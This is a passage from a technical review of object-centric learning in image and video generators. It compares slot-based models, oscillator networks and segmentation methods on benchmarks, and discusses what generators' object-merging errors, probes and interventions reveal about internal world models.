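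Akan and Yemez (2025), in *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, used a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion as the decoder. Its cross-attention layers take text as input, so their model, SlotAdapt, adds new ones for the slots. An extra vector carries information about the whole scene, and an added loss term trains the masks in Slot Attention to match those in the new layers.

The newest results come from *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026). Its method runs Slot Attention separately on each of the last four layers of a DINO encoder, then matches and fuses the slots that cover the same region. The researchers added it to DINOSAUR and to SPOT, a later slot model that also rebuilds features.

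The table compares these models on photographs from VOC, where many pictures have one large object, and COCO, where some have dozens of objects. Mean best overlap (mBO) is the average intersection over union between each real object and the mask that fits it best. Unlike FG-ARI, it penalises masks that spill into the background. All scores are percentages.

| Model | VOC: FG-ARI | VOC: mBO | COCO: FG-ARI | COCO: mBO |
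|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention with DINO encoder | 12.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 23.2 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| SlotDiffusion | 17.8 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 31.0 |
| SlotAdapt | 29.6 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 35.1 |
| SPOT | 19.7 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 34.7 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 20.6 | 51.3 | 35.6 | 34.8 |

Bock and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art, but they didn't compare their method with SlotAdapt, which scores slightly higher on mBO and much higher on FG-ARI. SlotAdapt also has the advantage of a large pretrained generator. Progress on COCO has been slow. DINOSAUR reached an mBO of 32.3% in 2022, and none of the later models in the table exceeds 35.1%.

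Slots make pictures easy to edit. With SlotDiffusion, users can remove an object from a CLEVRTex scene, insert it into another scene or swap the backgrounds of two scenes. SlotAdapt allows similar edits to photographs, such as replacing an object with a cow from a different picture. These edits are also interventions in the sense used for other generators. Removing one slot's vector removes one object and leaves the rest of the picture nearly unchanged, so the decoder must be using that slot to represent the object.

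The evidence for successful edits consists mainly of selected examples. For a broader measure, Akan and Yemez used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower score means a closer match. SlotAdapt scored 10.9 when it rebuilt photographs from their own slots and 40.6 when it made new scenes from recombined slots. SlotDiffusion scored 19.4 and 64.2 on the same tasks. Recombined scenes are therefore less realistic than rebuilt ones, but FID doesn't measure whether they contain the right objects.

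Making a new scene also requires a source of slots. SlotDiffusion groups similar slots from its training pictures, then picks slots from different groups. Before drawing, it rejects combinations whose masks overlap too much. Each slot therefore comes from an object that already had a place in a real or rendered picture, whereas a generator that starts from a prompt has to work out the layout itself.

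For video, SlotDiffusion uses the slots from each frame to predict starting values for the next frame's slots, so the same slot can follow an object. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) extends SlotAdapt to video by separating an object's identity from its pose and combining information across frames. This version can remove, replace or insert an object throughout a clip.

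### Grouping by synchrony

The main alternative to slots is von der Malsburg's idea that neurons representing the same object fire together. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a network called AKOrN on this principle. It uses a version of the Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step. In the original model, oscillator i has a phase θ_i that changes at the rate

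dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed, and J_ij is the strength of its connection with oscillator j. A positive connection pulls the two oscillators into step, and a negative one pushes them apart. In AKOrN, each oscillator is a vector of fixed length that can point in any direction, and the network learns the connections. Features that belong together should end up aligned.

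AKOrN doesn't need a slot for each object, but a separate clustering program has to group its output into objects. On CLEVRTex, it had an FG-ARI of 88.5%, well above the original Slot Attention but below the best slot model in the comparison, which had 92.9%. On scenes with new shapes and materials, AKOrN had the highest score, 87.7%. A similar network without AKOrN's oscillators often grouped parts of objects with the background.

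Miyato and colleagues then trained AKOrN on a large collection of photographs and tested it on VOC and COCO without further training. Its mBO was 52.0% on VOC, slightly higher than any model in the table above, and 31.3% on COCO, about the same as SlotDiffusion. Grouping can therefore be built into a network without separate containers. But AKOrN isn't a generator, and its design may make persistence difficult. Its oscillators have a fixed length, so they can't represent the absence of a feature. Miyato and colleagues expect AKOrN to do poorly on tasks that require remembering whether something was present.

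### Are slots necessary?

The best evidence for slots is that models can recombine them and, at least in simple scenes, handle more objects than were in their training scenes. Slots may also help with prediction. In a test on simulated videos, models had to predict whether two objects would touch. A model that used SlotDiffusion's slots was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for one that used features of whole frames. The models differed in other ways too, so the slots may not account for the whole difference.

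*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) develops an identifiability theory for objects. An identifiability theorem states conditions under which a model that fits its data must have found the true causes of that data, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the causes. Such a theorem could explain why slots work well in simple scenes, but it applies only to pictures that meet its conditions, and photographs may not.

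Supporters of slots also expect them to reduce the training data a model needs. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found a consistent lack of evidence for this.

They also argue that slots are no longer the best way to find objects. They compared several slot models with networks built for segmentation on MOVi-E, a set of computer-rendered scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects. The best slot model had an mBO of 29.9%. The original SAM reached 69.7%, and a segmentation network called HQES reached 63.8% after training on only 151,000 pictures. Neither had trained on MOVi-E. But segmentation networks learn from pictures in which people or software have already outlined the objects, and slot models don't get those outlines. The result shows that slots aren't needed to find objects when outlines are available for training.

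Rubinstein and colleagues still represent each object separately. In their method, a segmentation network outlines each object, and an encoder then processes each one on its own. On computer-generated pictures with misleading backgrounds, this method identified 78.5% of objects correctly with masks from HQES and 71.5% with masks from a slot model. Each object has its own vector, but the method separates objects in the picture instead of through competition between slots. The number of vectors can therefore vary with the number of objects.

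Slot models usually need someone to choose the number of slots in advance. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* found that this number affects whether objects stay whole or split into parts, and that a fixed number is often wrong. *MetaSlot* (2025) is one attempt to let the number vary.

Networks without slots also do well, which is evidence that slots aren't necessary. Vision transformers learn to bind features without them, and generators can be fine-tuned to outline separate objects. The leading image generators don't use slots, as far as their makers have disclosed. SlotAdapt gets much of its image quality from Stable Diffusion, which was trained without slots.

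Existing results don't settle whether slots would help a large generator, because the leading models have far more data and computing power than the slot models tested so far. A fair comparison would require training two large generators on the same data, one with slots and one without. *SlotDiffusion* reports that training with fewer noise levels improved the model's masks but made its pictures worse, so the settings that best separate objects may differ from those that produce the best pictures.

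### Does a slot hold exactly one object?

The Slot Attention formulas contain no term for objects. In the example with four patches, the slots separated red from blue, so slot A would have held both red patches even if they had belonged to different apples. Real feature vectors also contain information about position, which can help separate the apples, but the training only rewards a good reconstruction.

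Chakravarthy and colleagues point out that the competition doesn't require a slot's patches to be next to each other either, so one slot can claim patches scattered across the picture. They added a term that encourages each slot to take a compact region, away from the other slots' regions. With seven slots, this raised the FG-ARI on CLEVRTex from 45% to 65%. But favoring compact regions could mislead the model when something in front of an object splits the visible part in two.

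Slots often hold several objects of the same kind. Bock and colleagues found this in pictures with several people and describe it as a general problem of slot models. SPOT with MUFASA scored 51.3% mBO on VOC when each person or dog counted separately, but 59.8% when everything of the same kind counted as one region. Which objects share a slot also depends partly on the decoder. In DINOSAUR, a transformer that rebuilds the image features from all the slots together tends to put related objects in one slot, while a simpler network that decodes each slot separately is better at keeping them apart.

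Networks also make the opposite error, splitting one object across several slots. A transformer decoder sometimes used spare slots to split objects in computer-rendered scenes, and SPOT divided a dog's face in one photograph. Splitting isn't always a mistake, since SlotDiffusion's separation of portraits into face, hair, clothes and background is useful for changing a face, but it doesn't represent the person as one object.

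Even a slot that matches one object may contain traces of others, because attention weights never reach zero. In the four-patch example, slot A still took about 1% of each blue patch in the third round. The encoder may also have mixed information between patches before the slots began to compete.

A generator may still merge objects that have separate slots. SlotAdapt's frozen denoiser lets image patches exchange information through self-attention. Dahary and colleagues linked this kind of exchange to a generated crab and frog that shared features, and the same could happen when SlotAdapt draws two similar animals from separate slots. Akan and Yemez compared SlotAdapt's images mainly with those of other slot models, so it remains unclear whether slots make a generator less likely to merge objects.

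## What do the errors show about a model's internal world model?

Slots are one response to the suspicion that ordinary generators don't represent objects separately. That suspicion comes largely from visible errors, and researchers disagree about how much we can infer from them. They disagree most about whether video generators have a world model, an internal representation of how a scene is composed and changes, which a system uses to predict or produce what comes next.

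### World simulators or pixel predictors?

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced the video generator Sora and called scaling such models a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. People, animals and objects in Sora's clips often persisted while hidden or out of frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a burger kept its bite marks. OpenAI hadn't built any special treatment of objects or three-dimensional space into the model, so it described these abilities as "purely phenomena of scale". It also acknowledged that Sora didn't model shattering glass accurately, that food didn't always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI gave example clips as evidence, without error rates.

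OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) again attributed object permanence to more computing power in training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, said he thinks it emerges because every patch of a clip can exchange information with every other patch, so each has access to the whole scene. He also pointed out that some failures are the character's and not the model's. If a user requests a clip of a player shooting a free throw and the player misses, with the ball bouncing off the backboard, Sora 2 has still followed the laws of physics.

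Peebles's explanation shows how a model could get information about a hidden object, but not that the model keeps track of the object. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, V-JEPA 2's predictor lost track of a hidden ball even though the encoder still had information about it.

OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the research team will keep working on world simulation, now to advance robotics. Google's Genie 4, which appeared in October 2026, generates worlds that users can explore. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time.

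The best-known critic is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. When OpenAI presented Sora, he called predicting the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure" (quoted in The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds*). He objects mainly to the training goal. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he argues that most details of the next frame are unpredictable, so video generators have to invent plausible ones. He prefers networks that predict abstract features and ignore the unpredictable details, and says his company's V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events.

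The comparisons so far don't clearly favour his alternative. Probes on the generator WAN did better than probes on V-JEPA 2 in some tests, but recognition networks did as well or better in others. Xie and Alanwar's results show that a model can get better at flagging impossible events without learning to follow objects.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. LeCun describes a world model as one that predicts what the world will be like after you take an action, which makes it useful for planning (quoted in Brown University, 2026). A generator that only turns prompts into clips doesn't meet this definition, however few errors it makes. Genie 4 might meet it, even though its objects drift.

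In 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Sora couldn't have copied its strangest glitches from real footage, because objects don't pop in and out of existence there. He therefore blamed the way the model reconstructs the world, and didn't expect more data to solve the problem. Such glitches probably do arise inside the model, but that doesn't identify which part produces them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in the same year that researchers can't determine from behaviour alone whether a video generator has a world model, and that they also need evidence from inside it.

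### What a physics score measures

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe the dispute as whether video models are "world models" or "sophisticated pixel predictors". Supporters argue that a network can't predict the next frame well without learning how things move and fall. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on observation can't test what causes what, and that it can produce realistic clips by repeating common patterns.

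The Physics-IQ benchmark tests how well video models predict real events. It contains 66 scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives a single frame or up to three seconds of film and generates the next five seconds. Software compares the result with the real continuation. A score of 100 means that the generated clip is as close to the real one as two real recordings are to each other.

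The best of the eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora scored 10.0. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current generators. The scores also don't measure how well a model keeps objects separate. Three of the four parts of the score depend only on where, when and how much movement occurs. A clip in which two balls fuse but move to the right place could do well on these parts. A clip that cuts to another camera angle would lose many points, and Sora often added such cuts despite being prompted not to.

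Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic a model's clips looked and how well it did on physics. Across eight models, the correlation was −0.46, so the more realistic ones tended to do somewhat worse, but eight is too few to establish much. The negative sign also depends on Sora, which had the most realistic clips and the lowest physics score. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2.

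Some of their examples are more informative than the scores. In one clip, a burning match should go into water, but Runway Gen 3 adds a candle and lights it. The researchers consider this a hint of partial understanding, because candles at least go with matches. In another, Google's Lumiere turns a red pool table green. No second object is involved, so the model can't have swapped properties between objects. It probably associates pool tables with green, much as FLUX associates stop signs with red.

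### How much does one error prove?

An error is evidence that a model lacks object representations only if it is more likely in a model without them. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(error | no objects) / P(error | objects)

Suppose a generator that represents objects blends two similar animals in 5% of pictures, and one without object representations does so in 50%. (These figures are invented.) Finding a blend in one randomly chosen picture then multiplies the odds that the model doesn't represent objects by ten.

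But people who publish a striking failure have usually chosen it from many outputs. If they make 100 pictures and show one blend, the chance of having at least one to show is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

for the generator with object representations, and almost exactly 1 for the other. The odds hardly change. The same is true of a successful clip that a company has chosen from a hundred attempts.

Error rates for unselected pictures avoid this problem, but they are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a large generator with object representations would still blend two animals. Nano Banana Pro blended faces in about a quarter of Tian and colleagues' pictures, and we can't tell whether a model that represents people separately would do so less often.

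### Interference and hurried human vision

People's illusory conjunctions show that a system with object representations can still exchange features between objects.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that artificial networks make errors similar to people's, and for a similar reason. A network saves resources by using the same features to represent many objects, such as the same "red" for apples and cars. When it processes several objects at once, their representations can interfere with each other because they share features. People avoid this interference by attending to objects one at a time, and make more errors when they lack the time or attention to do so.

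The researchers tested four language models that accept pictures (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse). All eight models are now old, but the experiments are useful because several vary how many features the objects share.

In a visual search task, the language models had to say whether a picture contained a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 other objects. In a harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so it shared its shape with some objects and its color with others. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. Crowding alone can't explain the drop, because the pictures of circles were just as crowded.

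Campbell and colleagues then asked the generators for one to ten items of 100 kinds of food and animals, and people counted the items in the results. Accuracy was very high up to five items and dropped sharply from six. This looks similar to the limit for people, who can take in about four to six items at a glance without counting. But Jeong and colleagues' small diffusion models learned to draw up to ten spheres reliably when given enough training pictures, so the limit may depend on training as well as on interference.

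The language models also had to count shapes in pictures. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute both results to interference, since identical objects share all their features. But swapping the colours of two identical red squares changes nothing, so errors in counting identical objects must come from failing to keep them apart, not from matching features to the wrong objects.

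The most direct test uses what Campbell and colleagues call feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. Given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, a system that mixes up these features could report a yellow X. The language models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and the generators drew similar scenes of everyday objects from prompts. Both kinds of model made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

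This supports interference but doesn't show that it happens within the generators. When two objects share a colour, their descriptions in the prompt share a word, so the features may have mixed in the text encoder before the generator drew anything. Campbell and colleagues also left out pictures with more than three unrequested objects, which removed some of the worst failures. They report the generator results only by number of triplets, and scenes with more objects can contain more triplets, so the number of objects may explain part of the increase.

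In their last experiment, the language models had to match pairs of shapes that were related in the same way. Showing each pair in a separate picture usually helped. GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% in naming every feature and from 91% to 99% in matching the pairs. Gemini's accuracy in matching rose only from 56% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini had already named every feature correctly with all the pairs in one picture, so its difficulty must have been with the comparison itself. A model can therefore fail a task with several objects without failing to represent them.

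### Do binding errors show that a model has reusable features?

Campbell and colleagues conclude that binding errors are evidence that a model has learned something useful. If a network had a separate code for every combination, such as red-square and green-circle, the codes wouldn't share features that could interfere. On this view, a model that exchanges two objects' colours must represent colour separately from shape, which helps it to draw combinations it has never seen.

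The argument works only if we already know the error came from interference, because a model with one fixed code for "red stop sign" could also make FLUX's mistake of drawing a white stop sign as red.

They also suggest that if further training on scenes with several objects reduced binding errors, it would do so by replacing reusable features with fixed combinations, and the model would then generalise less well. Later experiments by Uselis and colleagues don't fit this prediction. Encoders trained on enough combinations could also bind features in new combinations, at least in artificial scenes with up to two objects.

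Illusory conjunctions in people show only that such errors are compatible with object representations. We know people have those representations from other evidence, such as the object-reviewing experiment and their ability to track several moving objects. Similar errors in a generator therefore can't show that it represents objects.

People also do better when they have more time to look, but more denoising steps don't necessarily improve a generator's output. In Fu and colleagues' tests, extra steps made hands clearer without correcting the number of fingers. Each step processes the whole picture at once, so adding steps isn't like looking at one finger after another.

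People in experiments on illusory conjunctions report on objects they are shown, but a generator has to create its objects. It may fail while deciding where to put them or while drawing them, and the experiments test neither task.

### Four explanations of a merged animal

When a generator blends a dog and a goat, there are at least four possible explanations:

- No objects: the model has features for dogs, goats and fur, but nothing groups the features of one animal.
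- Interference: the model represents two animals, but their features mix because they share the same resources.
- Unused information: the model keeps the animals apart internally, but the computation that draws the details doesn't use this.
- Misrouted prompt: the model can keep two animals apart, but the text encoder or cross-attention sends a word's features to the wrong one.

"Unused" here means that the model uses the information in some steps or tasks, but not when it draws the details that merge.

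The table shows what each explanation predicts. These are tendencies, because each explanation comes in several versions.

| Test | No objects | Interference | Unused information | Misrouted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More similar objects | More errors | More errors, especially with shared features | Little change | More errors if their words have similar vectors |
| More objects | More errors | More errors, especially with shared features | Little change | More errors as the prompt gets longer |
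| No prompt | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| Recognition tests | Fails on several objects of one kind | Fails when objects share many features | Passes | Passes, unless the test uses captions |
| Probes as the animals merge | Find categories but no instances | Find two instances with mixed features | Find two intact instances | Find two instances, one with the wrong features |
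| Repair by intervention | Works only if someone supplies the layout | Blocking exchange between the animals works | Strengthening the internal distinction works | Correcting the links from words works |

Ventura and colleagues found that FLUX mostly exchanged features between similar animals. This is the most familiar pattern in the errors, but one of the least useful for choosing between the four explanations, because three of them can account for it. A better test would vary how much the animals look alike while keeping the words for them equally similar.

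Models without captions draw extra fingers, so misrouting can't be a general explanation for the errors. But mode interpolation may produce some of these extra fingers, and they don't show why two named animals blend.

Recognition results are hard to explain if the models have no object representations at all. A video generator's activations distinguished two identical balls in real footage, and Vision Banana could outline separate people even though its base model, Nano Banana Pro, often blended their faces. The models may have information about separate objects that they don't use when drawing, or the representations of different objects may interfere with each other only while the model is drawing. Vision Banana's merging errors in crowded pictures are also consistent with interference.

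The most decisive test would apply probes to pictures in which objects merge, and nobody appears to have run it on a large generator. Researchers could use one prompt with many starting noises, since the same generator often draws two separate animals from some noises and a blend from others. They would train a probe on the pictures of separate animals and apply it at every denoising step of the blended ones. If the probe never detected two instances, that would favour the no-objects explanation for those pictures. If it detected two intact instances until the last step, the later computation would have caused the blend. If it detected two at first and then lost them, researchers could look for the layer where their features began to mix.

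Repairs suggest that different errors have different causes. Bounded Attention kept the hamster and the squirrel distinct by blocking the exchange of information between them, which is consistent with interference, but the user had supplied a box for each animal. DeLeaker is better evidence because it needs no boxes. Its most effective change strengthened the link between each animal and its own word, which points to misrouting as well as interference. The pirate and the parrot needed corrections to several links, so the errors in one clip can have more than one cause.

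### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does in a particular situation. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a machine may fail a test because superficial limits keep it from showing its competence, and that fair comparisons with people should remove those limits or impose the same ones on people.

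Generators often face limits of this kind. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium classified images much better once Jeong and colleagues gave more weight to the informative noise levels, and Veo 3 outlined objects better on a green background than on a white one. In both cases, the network could do more than its lower score indicated.

The distinction can also excuse every failure if researchers keep adding help until the model succeeds, so it matters whether the help contains the answer. Jeong and colleagues' weights on noise levels didn't contain it, so the higher score reflects the model's competence. Zhao and colleagues' boxes in the starting noise gave the model the number of rabbits, which was the answer.

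Choosing the best of several outputs also adds information. Someone who knows the answer and picks one of N outputs can add up to log₂ N bits. Suppose a model has to decide whether the square is red and the circle blue or the other way round, which is a one-bit choice. A model that guesses will be right at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, and in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Success in the best of ten is therefore almost no evidence that the model binds each color to the correct shape, though it would be stronger evidence in a task with thousands of possible answers.

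A model can also perform well without being competent. For example, Kang and colleagues' video models predicted familiar motion accurately but often failed outside the range of their training.

### What errors, probes and interventions allow us to conclude

An error in one picture shows that the whole system, including the text encoder and the sampling method, can fail in that situation. The error rate across a representative set of prompts shows how reliable the system is. To conclude anything about the cause, researchers need to vary one factor for which the competing explanations predict different effects, as Campbell and colleagues did with shared features, and keep the number of objects and the length of the prompt the same.

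A successful probe shows that information is available in a particular form, at a particular layer and denoising step, for the input the network received. So Esmati and colleagues' reverse-sampling probes, for example, don't show what a generator tracks while making its own clip. A probe can help explain an error only if researchers apply it to the outputs that contain the error. If the probe fails on those outputs, the information may still be present in another form or elsewhere in the network.

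A successful intervention shows that the model uses the pattern that researchers changed. For that pattern to count as a representation of an object, changing it should affect only that object, even when another object of the same kind is present.

Training a model further is not an intervention in this sense, because it can create the ability researchers are looking for. For example, V-JEPA 2's predictor reliably tracked balls in moving boxes only after Xie and Alanwar trained it to do so.
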